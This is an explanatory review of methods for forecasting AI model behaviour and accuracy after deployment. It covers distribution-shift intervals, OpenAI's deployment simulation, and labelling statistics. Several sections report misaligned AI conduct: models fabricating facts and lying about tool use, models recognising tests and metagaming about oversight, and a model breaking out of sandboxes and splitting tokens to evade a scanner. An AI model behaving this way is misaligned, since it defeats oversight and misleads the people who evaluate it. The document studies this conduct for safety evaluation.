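There is a theoretical reason why the visible change might predict the hidden one. If two populations differ through a large number of small, unrelated causes, these should disturb the inputs and the relation about equally. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, describe a model of this kind:

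1. Divide the population into m equally common cells, each containing a few combinations of input and outcome.
2. Multiply the frequency of each cell by an independent random factor.
3. Rescale the frequencies so that they add up to 1.

They prove that when m is large, the average of any quantity moves by a random amount that follows a bell curve around zero. Its standard deviation is δ times the standard deviation of the quantity itself, where

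δ = (standard deviation of the factors / mean of the factors) / √m

If there are 400 cells and the factors' standard deviation equals their mean, δ is 0.05. Averages then move as much as they would in a random sample of 400 people from the old population, no matter how many test cases the forecaster has.

The model is useful because δ is the same for every quantity. Average age, the share of hard inputs and the deployed model's error rate all move by a similar number of their own standard deviations, so a forecaster can estimate δ from the inputs and apply it to the loss.

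The same disturbances change a group's average more when the group is rare or its outcomes are noisy. In the easy/hard example, with δ at 0.05, accuracy would typically move by 1.1 points on easy inputs and 7.7 points on hard ones. A fall from 60% to 45% on hard inputs would then be about two standard deviations, which is unusual but not very surprising.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler found some support for the model in data on gene activity in 44 human tissues. Under the model, many unrelated quantities should shift together if two populations share some of their disturbances. They took 1,000 random pairs of genes and compared how strongly the two genes' activity was related in different tissues. For some tissues, the values lay fairly close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.71 in one example. In another, the R² was 0.02, which under the model suggests that the two tissues share few disturbances.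 They also cite work that used the model successfully for changes over time in the placement of refugees.

### An interval for a new population

A simplified interval for a model's accuracy takes four steps:

1. For each of several uncorrelated features, divide the change in its average by its standard deviation in the evaluation data.
2. Estimate δ as the square root of the average squared result.
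3. Reweight the evaluation results to the new mix of inputs, as under covariate shift.
4. Multiply δ by the standard deviation of the losses around their conditional averages, and by a factor that sets the confidence level.

Suppose the developers in the easy/hard example have ten features for a new customer and estimate δ at 0.05. Hard inputs have risen from 10% to 11.5%, so the reweighted forecast is 91.0%. The losses have a standard deviation of 0.258 around their group averages. Student's t distribution gives a factor of 2.23 for a 95% interval based on ten features.

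Margin: 2.23 × 0.05 × 0.258 = 2.9 points

The interval runs from 88.1% to 93.9%, not counting sampling error in the test results. With only one feature, the factor would be 12.7 and the margin more than 16 points, because a single feature provides little information about δ.

Small samples also make δ look too large. With 1,000 inputs from each population, chance alone would produce standardized differences of about 0.045. The forecaster needs more inputs than that or has to subtract the sampling error.

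In the worst case, where disturbances of the same size are arranged to favour the cases that the model gets wrong, accuracy could fall from 91.5% to about 64%. Under the random model, the typical change is 1.4 points, about a twentieth of that drop, because the 400 disturbances mostly cancel out. The narrow interval therefore depends on the assumption that the disturbances are not aligned with the model's errors.

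### When the random model should fail

A deliberate change of users does line them up. Suppose the company starts selling to a new kind of customer, and hard inputs rise from 10% to 40%, a change of 1 standard deviation, while nine other features move by only 0.05. The formula gives a δ of 0.32 and a margin of 18 points around the forecast of 81%. With 99 other features, all moving by 0.05, the margin would shrink to under 6 points, although the customers and the model are the same. If accuracy on hard inputs fell to 45%, the true figure of 75% would lie inside the first interval and just outside the second. The formula is therefore of little use here, because its margin depends on how many irrelevant features the company records.

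In this case, the forecaster can see the problem in advance, because under the random model the standardized changes should look like draws from one bell curve, and a feature that moves 20 times as far as the others doesn't fit. Ordinary reweighting is a better starting point for such a change, but the forecaster also needs separate evidence on whether accuracy within each group will hold.

Failures are more dangerous when the inputs still look normal. An adversary can search for ordinary-looking inputs that the model gets wrong, and a new rule can change the correct answers to familiar questions. In both cases the features barely change, so the estimate of δ is close to zero and the formula gives a narrow interval around an accuracy that no longer applies.

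Commercial decisions can have similar effects without anyone intending harm. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large American online retailer that used a model to predict which customers would leave. After a marketing campaign changed the mix of customers, the model did substantially worse on the new customers. The company discovered this a few months later, when it could see who had left.

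## How well can a language model's behaviour be forecast before release?

Developers can forecast common kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat fairly well, as long as the new model faces much the same conversations as its predecessor. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which reports that the median forecast differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5 and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. Forecasts of very rare behaviour are rougher, and current methods mostly cannot account for inputs that arise only because a model has new tools or capabilities.

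### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full account of OpenAI's method, which has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model. Pick a user message at random, keep the conversation up to that point and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
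3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important ones to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and use its rate among the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The old conversations stand in for the inputs in Q, so the forecaster doesn't need importance weights. The loss is 1 if a reply shows the misbehaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast will be right only if the new model's users send conversations similar to the old ones and the model responds to a given conversation in the simulation as it would in use. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades both the simulated and the real replies, so any misbehaviour it can't recognize will be missing from both the forecast and the check against real replies.

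The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded conversations from business accounts, conversations with its coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were misaligned actions, such as lying about using tools.

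### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

- **H1:** The simulation forecasts rates better than assuming that each rate stays the same as it was for GPT-5.2.
- **H2:** The simulation forecasts rates better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. (The researchers converted these test scores into rates using data from three earlier models.)
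- **H3:** No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

The table shows some of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
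| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low.

Across all 20 behaviours and three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

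In the registered tests, the simulation beat the difficult prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047 for H2). It beat last period's rates on 11 of 20, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for H1), so the study does not support H1. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, so the simulation's forecast for fabricated facts, which was too low by a factor of 2.5, hurt its score more in this comparison than its forecast for calculator hacking did.

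The simulation's forecast came closer to the actual rate than last period's rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about these large changes. However, nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change this much, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every one of them.

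OpenAI's headline figure is that the simulation predicted the direction of such large changes 92% of the time (12 of 13), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for the difficult prompts. The 13 changes came from three releases, and the researchers analyzed nine of the changes retrospectively. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were for extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the test prompts, so the comparison was a tie. With small changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts on 16.

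Only the first set of forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026, was made before GPT-5.4 came out. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected errors in the figures for both baselines. They therefore say that the p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation of H2. For the March forecasts, before those corrections, the p-values were 0.64 for H1 and 0.13 for H2.

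An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, as H3 predicted. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches any kind that occurs at least ten times in its sample of about 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is limited. A retrospective audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking, which was new in that model, but this is only one behaviour and a fairly common one.

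All these comparisons with real use come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat them because the conversations are private. OpenAI's public post leaves out the H1 result.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the conversations changed or because the simulation didn't reproduce real use. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running a further simulation after release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it answers conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then:

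forecast / actual = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the error from a changed mix of inputs, since only the source of the conversations changes while the model and the simulation stay the same. The second bracket compares simulated and real replies to the same population of conversations. If x is the recorded conversation, this tests whether m(x) is the same in the simulation as in use. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. For example, if using old conversations doubles the estimated rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right.

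The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have fixed this, but the study includes no later chat release to show how much the fix helped.

Before release, a forecaster can check whether simulation misstates how often a behaviour occurs by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate with the known one. If the behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 real replies but only 3 of every 100,000 simulated ones, a forecast for the same behaviour in the next model deserves little trust. Multiplying that forecast by ten would be reasonable only if the simulation lowers the behaviour's rate by the same factor in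 both models.

The mix of conversations mattered less, but the models were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the result does not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that a typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. This suggests sampling from only the most recent weeks, whereas they sampled from the whole period. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT may explain some of the variation.

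### Simulating tools

Simulations are hardest to make realistic when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk causing the harm the forecast is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

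- the original session, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, another model saw one real and one simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

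A GPT-5.4-based judge could not tell the two apart, but this doesn't show that forecasts made this way are accurate. As a partial check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and got misbehaviour rates close to the real ones, which OpenAI describes as "just about" within the margins of error. They also forecast rates for its successor, GPT-5.5, but do not report how accurate those forecasts were. The original session may also help less when a new model approaches a task differently, which is when a forecast is most needed.

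### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the chat forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection was made in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for their transcripts. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, only a little better than chance.

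Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For misaligned actions, the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read it and 3.1 when it couldn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor could therefore use public conversations to tell common problems from rare ones and to compare models from different companies. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may be less informative about models from companies other than OpenAI.

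### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes when it is being tested. If the model then acts differently, forecasts based on the test are less reliable, because it will not behave the same way on the same task in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 99% of test tasks and 5% of real tasks as tests.

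Rate in the tests: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.11%

Rate in use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.96%

The true rate is almost nine times the forecast, even if the tasks are identical. Reweighting the tasks wouldn't help, because their mix hasn't changed. If the forecaster counts the signs of a test as part of the input, m(x) may be stable, but test and deployment inputs then have almost no overlap. Inputs without those signs hardly ever occur in the tests.

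Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how it is being overseen. The table gives the percentage of cases:

| Source | Identified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
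|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 100.0 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.0 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.0 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

The copy of GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

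Recognizing a test may not change a model's results. For example, a model has little reason to answer differently because it knows it is taking a mathematics exam. The concern is greater for alignment tests, and some evidence supports it. A monitor rated how much explicit awareness of an alignment test had influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.14 in tests for scheming and 0.0006 in real use. These ratings depend on the model writing down what influenced it.

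The similar figures for real and simulated conversations are reassuring, but they don't prove that a model can't tell the two apart. The detector judged each transcript separately and might have done better comparing a real and a simulated version side by side, as in the tool experiment. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that tool errors can make a model suspect a test, and suggests this is why the rate is slightly lower in simulations without simulated tools. If so, a simulation in which tools always work could also miss any misbehaviour that tool failures cause.

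### Forecasting rare behaviour

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A model used billions of times can still produce many such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates these risks by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a smaller sample.

One method estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that fails to elicit dangerous instructions in one attempt may still succeed once in a thousand attempts. The method converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. If the points lie on a straight line, the method extends the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

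On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose this factor is 0.75 and the worst prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability p of 1%. Then −log p is 4.61 (natural logarithm).

Worst in 10,000: −log p = 0.75 × 4.61 = 3.45, so p = 3.2%

Worst in 100,000: −log p = 0.75 × 3.45 = 2.59, so p = 7.5%

The same line also gives estimates of how many prompts will exceed some threshold and how likely it is that at least one reply in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. That likelihood can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to elicit the behaviour. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 0.001%.

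Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' method forecast too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

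Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that sampled full replies, the method correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the tests used its Claude models.

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A tiny violation hardly affects a forecast of the average, but it can make a tail forecast badly wrong. Suppose one deployment prompt in 100,000 is of a new kind that elicits the behaviour 90% of the time. The average rate rises by only 0.0009 percentage points. But a million prompts will include about ten of the new kind, so the highest elicitation probability will be about 90%, whatever the line predicted. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail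 Predictably*, prove more generally that however close two distributions are by two common measures, their highest risks can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment.

The forecast can fail in a similar way without any shift if the test sample contains no prompts of a rare, dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all 11 models they tested, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

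### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can give a good forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the highest risks in the deployment part from the test part, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could also reduce this error by becoming more dangerous on the test prompts, so they block changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk.

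In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 would contain none about 87% of the time, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. One kind of training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, but training the model simply to lower its risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the two kinds of training improved the forecast about equally.

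Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a shift by drawing all the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and all the deployment prompts from the others. Before training, the shift raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, almost as much as without the shift. However, the model had seen examples of the deployment prompts during training, so a developer can prepare for a shift this way only if they can sample the future prompts.

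After an earlier attempt ruined the models' replies, the researchers used a gentler version of the training for toxic WildChat prompts, which changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. Training against a risk score can also make the score a less reliable measure of risk. For example, a model scored only on the first word of its reply might learn to reveal the password later. The researchers checked longer replies from a version with 4 billion parameters and found no such leaks after training. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

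### Predicting success from a task's demands

A forecaster may also want to know how a model will do on tasks that differ from those in its tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by its demands, which a language model rates on 18 scales. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual or long the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, since a question with four options is easier to guess than an open one.

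Length has its own scale because a longer task can be harder without requiring more skill. A model that gets simple sums right 97% of the time will get ten in a row right only 74% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues gave each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks 19 numerical ratings, and recorded which questions 15 language models answered correctly. For each model, they trained a simple predictor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the ratings. They compared these predictors with others that used the question's text, either as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings) or as input to another language model trained for the task.

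The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a random question the model got right higher than a random question it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks: AUROC, error | New tasks: AUROC, error | New benchmarks: AUROC, error |
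|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 0.84, 1.1 | 0.81, 2.2 | 0.75, 3.7 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81, 3.2 | 0.74, 4.7 | 0.48, 11.4 |
| Trained language model | 0.84, 4.3 | 0.79, 7.5 | 0.69, 12.1 |

All three predictors did well on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the one based on word embeddings was no better than guessing, while the one based on demands still worked fairly well. This suggests that success is linked more stably to demands than to wording. NIST, by contrast, found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for language models.

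Calibration error matters more than AUROC for forecasting average accuracy on a set of tasks. If a predictor's average calibration error on a set of questions is 3.7 points, its forecast of the model's overall accuracy on that set is off by at most 3.7 points, though the error on any one benchmark within the set could be larger.

The demand-based predictor was less reliable for the models that reason before answering. The predictor's AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to a shortage of very hard questions, and stronger models released since then would make that shortage worse. Because the tests used benchmark questions with known answers, they don't show whether the same scales predict success in long conversations, or whether a model will misbehave.

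### New tools and powers

A more capable model receives inputs that its predecessor never did, because people give it new kinds of jobs and its own actions take it into new situations. An agent that can work for five hours will encounter error messages, permissions and half-finished work that no agent limited to ten minutes has encountered. Conversations with the old model can't contain these inputs, so the overlap assumption fails. Replaying more of those conversations, or oversampling the riskiest ones, wouldn't supply the missing inputs.

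Longer tasks give a model more chances to misbehave, even if its behaviour at each step is stable. Suppose it takes a harmful action in 0.1% of steps, independently of earlier steps. The chance of at least one harmful action is about 1% in a ten-step task and 26% in a 300-step task. A forecaster who measured the rate per task on ten-step tasks and assumed it would be the same for 300-step tasks would underestimate it by a factor of about 26.

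In July 2026, OpenAI reported that when employees began using a new model internally, it behaved in ways its earlier tests had not shown. In pursuit of narrow goals, the model broke out of sandboxes (restricted computing spaces meant to contain it) and split tokens so that a scanner would not detect them. It also carried out sequences of actions that looked misaligned as a whole, although no single action would have raised an alarm. OpenAI is again the only source for this account. Its chat test of deployment simulation graded only the next reply, so the method as tested could miss such a pattern even if the old conversations led up to it.

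## How much post-deployment data is needed?

The amount depends on what the data are for. In the easy/hard example, fewer than 60 graded answers are usually enough to notice that accuracy has dropped from 91.5% to 81%. Measuring the new accuracy to within two points takes about 1,480 graded answers, and showing that a serious failure affects fewer than one answer in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Assuming that some things have stayed the same can greatly reduce the first two numbers, but usually because the evaluator doesn't collect the data that would test those assumptions.

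### Measuring accuracy to within two points

Suppose the developers want to estimate deployment accuracy to within two points with 95% confidence, and 40% of users' inputs are hard. If they know that the model still gets 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones right, they only need to estimate the share of hard inputs, h. Accuracy is 0.95 − 0.35h, so they can tolerate an error of 0.02/0.35, or about 5.7 points, in h.

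Unlabelled inputs needed: 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.02/0.35)² = 283

Someone has to sort these inputs into easy and hard, but the answers don't need grading. If the developers assume nothing about the two accuracies, they have to grade a random sample of deployment answers.

Labelled cases needed: 1.96² × 0.81 × 0.19 / 0.02² ≈ 1,480

The first calculation assumes the two accuracies are known exactly, but they are estimated from the 1,000 test cases used earlier, only 100 of which were hard. This gives the forecast a margin of error of 3.9 points even when the mix is known. Estimating the mix from 283 inputs widens the margin to about 4.4 points. More unlabelled inputs would narrow it, but not below 3.9 points.

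Developers can also grade only the answers to hard inputs if they know the mix and trust the 95% accuracy on the other inputs, but suspect that users' hard inputs are hard in a new way. A five-point error in the accuracy on hard inputs changes the estimate of overall accuracy by two points.

Labelled hard cases needed: 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.02/0.4)² = 369

If accuracy on easy inputs has fallen to 90%, this estimate will be three points too high no matter how many hard answers they grade.

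All these counts are for one deployment. A forecast for the next hospital or customer depends more on the number of past environments than on the number of cases from each.

### Detecting a drop

Noticing a large drop takes far less data than measuring it. Write p₀ for the old accuracy and p₁ for the new one. The number of labelled cases needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

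The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop to p₁.

From 91.5% to 81%: (0.459 + 0.330)² / 0.105² = 57 cases

Smaller drops take many more cases to detect. A fall to 88% takes 438, and a fall to 90% takes about 2,250. A test that detects no drop is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. With 57 cases, the developers would detect a fall to 88% only about a quarter of the time.

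To check an assumption behind a forecast, it helps to sample where the assumption could fail. Suppose accuracy on hard inputs has dropped from 60% to 50%, which lowers overall accuracy from 81% to 77%. Detecting this from a random sample of all answers takes 625 labels. Detecting it from hard answers alone takes far fewer:

From 60% to 50%: (0.806 + 0.421)² / 0.10² = 151 hard cases

The developers would have to sort about 378 deployment inputs to find 151 hard ones, but they would grade only those 151.

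Again, this calculation treats the old figure of 60% as exact. If it came from 100 test cases, its standard error is 4.9 points, and even unlimited deployment labels would give only about a 65% chance of detecting the drop. With equal numbers of old and new cases, the developers would need about 306 hard cases in each set to raise that chance to 80%. A later check therefore depends partly on testing enough inputs of the relevant kind before release.

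### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A forecast that isn't reliable enough to replace labels can still reduce the number needed. Suppose an automatic grader marks every deployment answer as right or wrong, and people check a random sample. The difference between the grader's marks on that sample and its marks on all the other answers shows whether the sample happened to contain unusually many bad answers. The estimate corrects for this:

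estimated error rate = error rate in the sample − η × (rate flagged in the sample − rate flagged elsewhere)

Here η sets the strength of the correction. Statisticians call a correction of this kind a control variate. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the idea for machine learning predictions in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to deployed models.

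Suppose people find errors in 20% of the sample, and the grader flags 22% of the sample and 20.9% of other answers. The sample was then slightly worse than average, by the grader's measure. With η = 0.68, the estimated error rate is 20% − 0.68 × 1.1% = 19.3%.

The number of labels this saves depends on r, the correlation between the grader's marks and the true errors. When there are many more unlabelled than labelled answers, the best choice of η multiplies the variance by 1 − r². Suppose the grader flags 80% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. In the running example that gives r = 0.70, so the variance falls by about half and about 745 labels are enough instead of 1,480. If there were only as many unlabelled answers as labelled ones, the saving would be about a quarter.

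The forecast from the easy/hard split can be used in the same way. It predicts an error rate of 5% for each easy input and 40% for each hard one. These predictions have a correlation of only 0.44 with the actual errors, because the split doesn't show which hard answers are wrong. The forecast therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 19%, to about 1,200. If its predicted error rates were ten percentage points too high for every input, the reduction would be the same, because a constant error cancels in the correction.

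This is the main attraction of the method compared with label-free estimates. A bad grader wastes effort but doesn't bias the result, and neither P(Y|X) nor m(x) has to be stable. The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator used earlier for covariate shift, except that the labelled cases now come from Q itself. But the people who check the sample must grade correctly, and two further conditions matter:

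- The labelled answers must be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. If people check mostly answers that users complained about, the correction won't remove the bias.
- The grader and η must not depend on the labels used in the estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues calculate η from earlier labels only.

### Choosing which answers to grade

Developers can also need fewer labels if they choose which answers to grade. In stratified sampling, they fix in advance the number of answers they grade from each group, then weight the results by the groups' shares in deployment. Grading 60% easy and 40% hard answers, to match deployment, again requires about 1,200 labels for a two-point margin. The number is the same because both methods remove the variation from sampling too many or too few hard answers.

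Hard answers are less predictable than easy ones, so it is more efficient to grade more of them. The best allocation makes each group's share of the labels proportional to its share of deployment times the standard deviation of its losses:

Easy: 0.6 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.131

Hard: 0.4 × √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.196

The developers need about 1,030 labels in total, and 60% of them should go to hard answers. The unweighted accuracy in this sample would be 74%, so the weights are essential.

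Active testing extends this to individual inputs. A second model estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, and the developers grade the more doubtful answers with higher probability. They then weight each error they find by one divided by the probability of grading that answer. Suppose there are 10,000 deployment answers, and the developers grade each easy one with probability 5% and each hard one with probability 15%. On average, they grade 300 easy answers and find 15 errors, and grade 600 hard answers and find 240. After weighting, these count as 300 and 1,600 errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 19%.

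Unweighted error rate: 255 / 900 = 28%

Weighted error rate: (15/0.05 + 240/0.15) / 10,000 = 19%

The weighted estimate is unbiased if every answer has some chance of being graded, the developers record that chance correctly, and they set it before seeing the grade. They can update the chances as grades come in, as long as each update affects only later choices of which answers to grade.

The usual danger is a confident mistake by the second model. If it rates a wrong answer as almost certainly right and gives it a 0.1% chance of being graded, that error counts as 1,000 errors when it is graded. Most samples will miss such errors and make the deployed model look better than it is, while a few will include one and make it look much worse. The estimate is therefore right on average but of little use from any one sample. Setting a minimum chance of, say, 2% limits the weights to 50 but means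 grading more answers that are probably right.

### Re-estimating only what has changed

Grading only hard answers saved labels because the developers took one number from the past and re-estimated the other. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, apply the same idea to repairing a model whose relation to the outcome drifts over time. They consider a linear model, which predicts the outcome by multiplying each input feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. Some combinations of features keep the same relation to the outcome throughout the past data, even if no single feature does. The method has four steps:

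1. Look for groups of feature combinations that remained uncorrelated with one another throughout the past.
2. Check which groups also kept the same coefficients. These form the invariant subspace, and the others form the residual subspace.
3. Estimate the invariant coefficients from the whole history.
4. Estimate the remaining coefficients from recent data only.

If no recent outcomes are available, the model can use the invariant part on its own.

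The saving comes from having fewer parameters to estimate from scarce data. With p coefficients, m recent cases and noise of variance σ², refitting the whole model adds roughly σ²p/m to the mean squared error. If only some of the coefficients are changing, and the history contains n cases, the figure becomes

σ² × (number of stable coefficients / n + number of changing coefficients / m)

In the main simulation by Lazzaretto and colleagues, seven of the ten coefficients are stable and three change, the history contains 6,000 cases, and the noise has a variance of 0.64. With 30 recent cases:

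Refitting everything: 0.64 × 10/30 = 0.213

Refitting three coefficients: 0.64 × (7/6,000 + 3/30) = 0.065

Refitting everything would take about 100 recent cases to match the second figure. These figures are approximate and assume the subspaces are already known. In the simulations, the method had to find the subspaces itself. Its advantage was clearest with the shortest recent windows, and the two approaches became comparable with longer ones.

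The method assumes that the stable part will remain stable. If one of its coefficients moves by 0.5, for a feature combination with a variance of 1, the mean squared error rises by 0.5² = 0.25, nearly four times the estimation error above. Additional recent data doesn't reduce this error, because the method never re-estimates that coefficient. Refitting everything would be better if the coefficient moved by more than about 0.39 with 30 recent cases, or more than about 0.06 with 1,000. Developers therefore have less reason to rely on the old relation as labels accumulate, and they can use the same labels to test whether the "stable" coefficients still fit.

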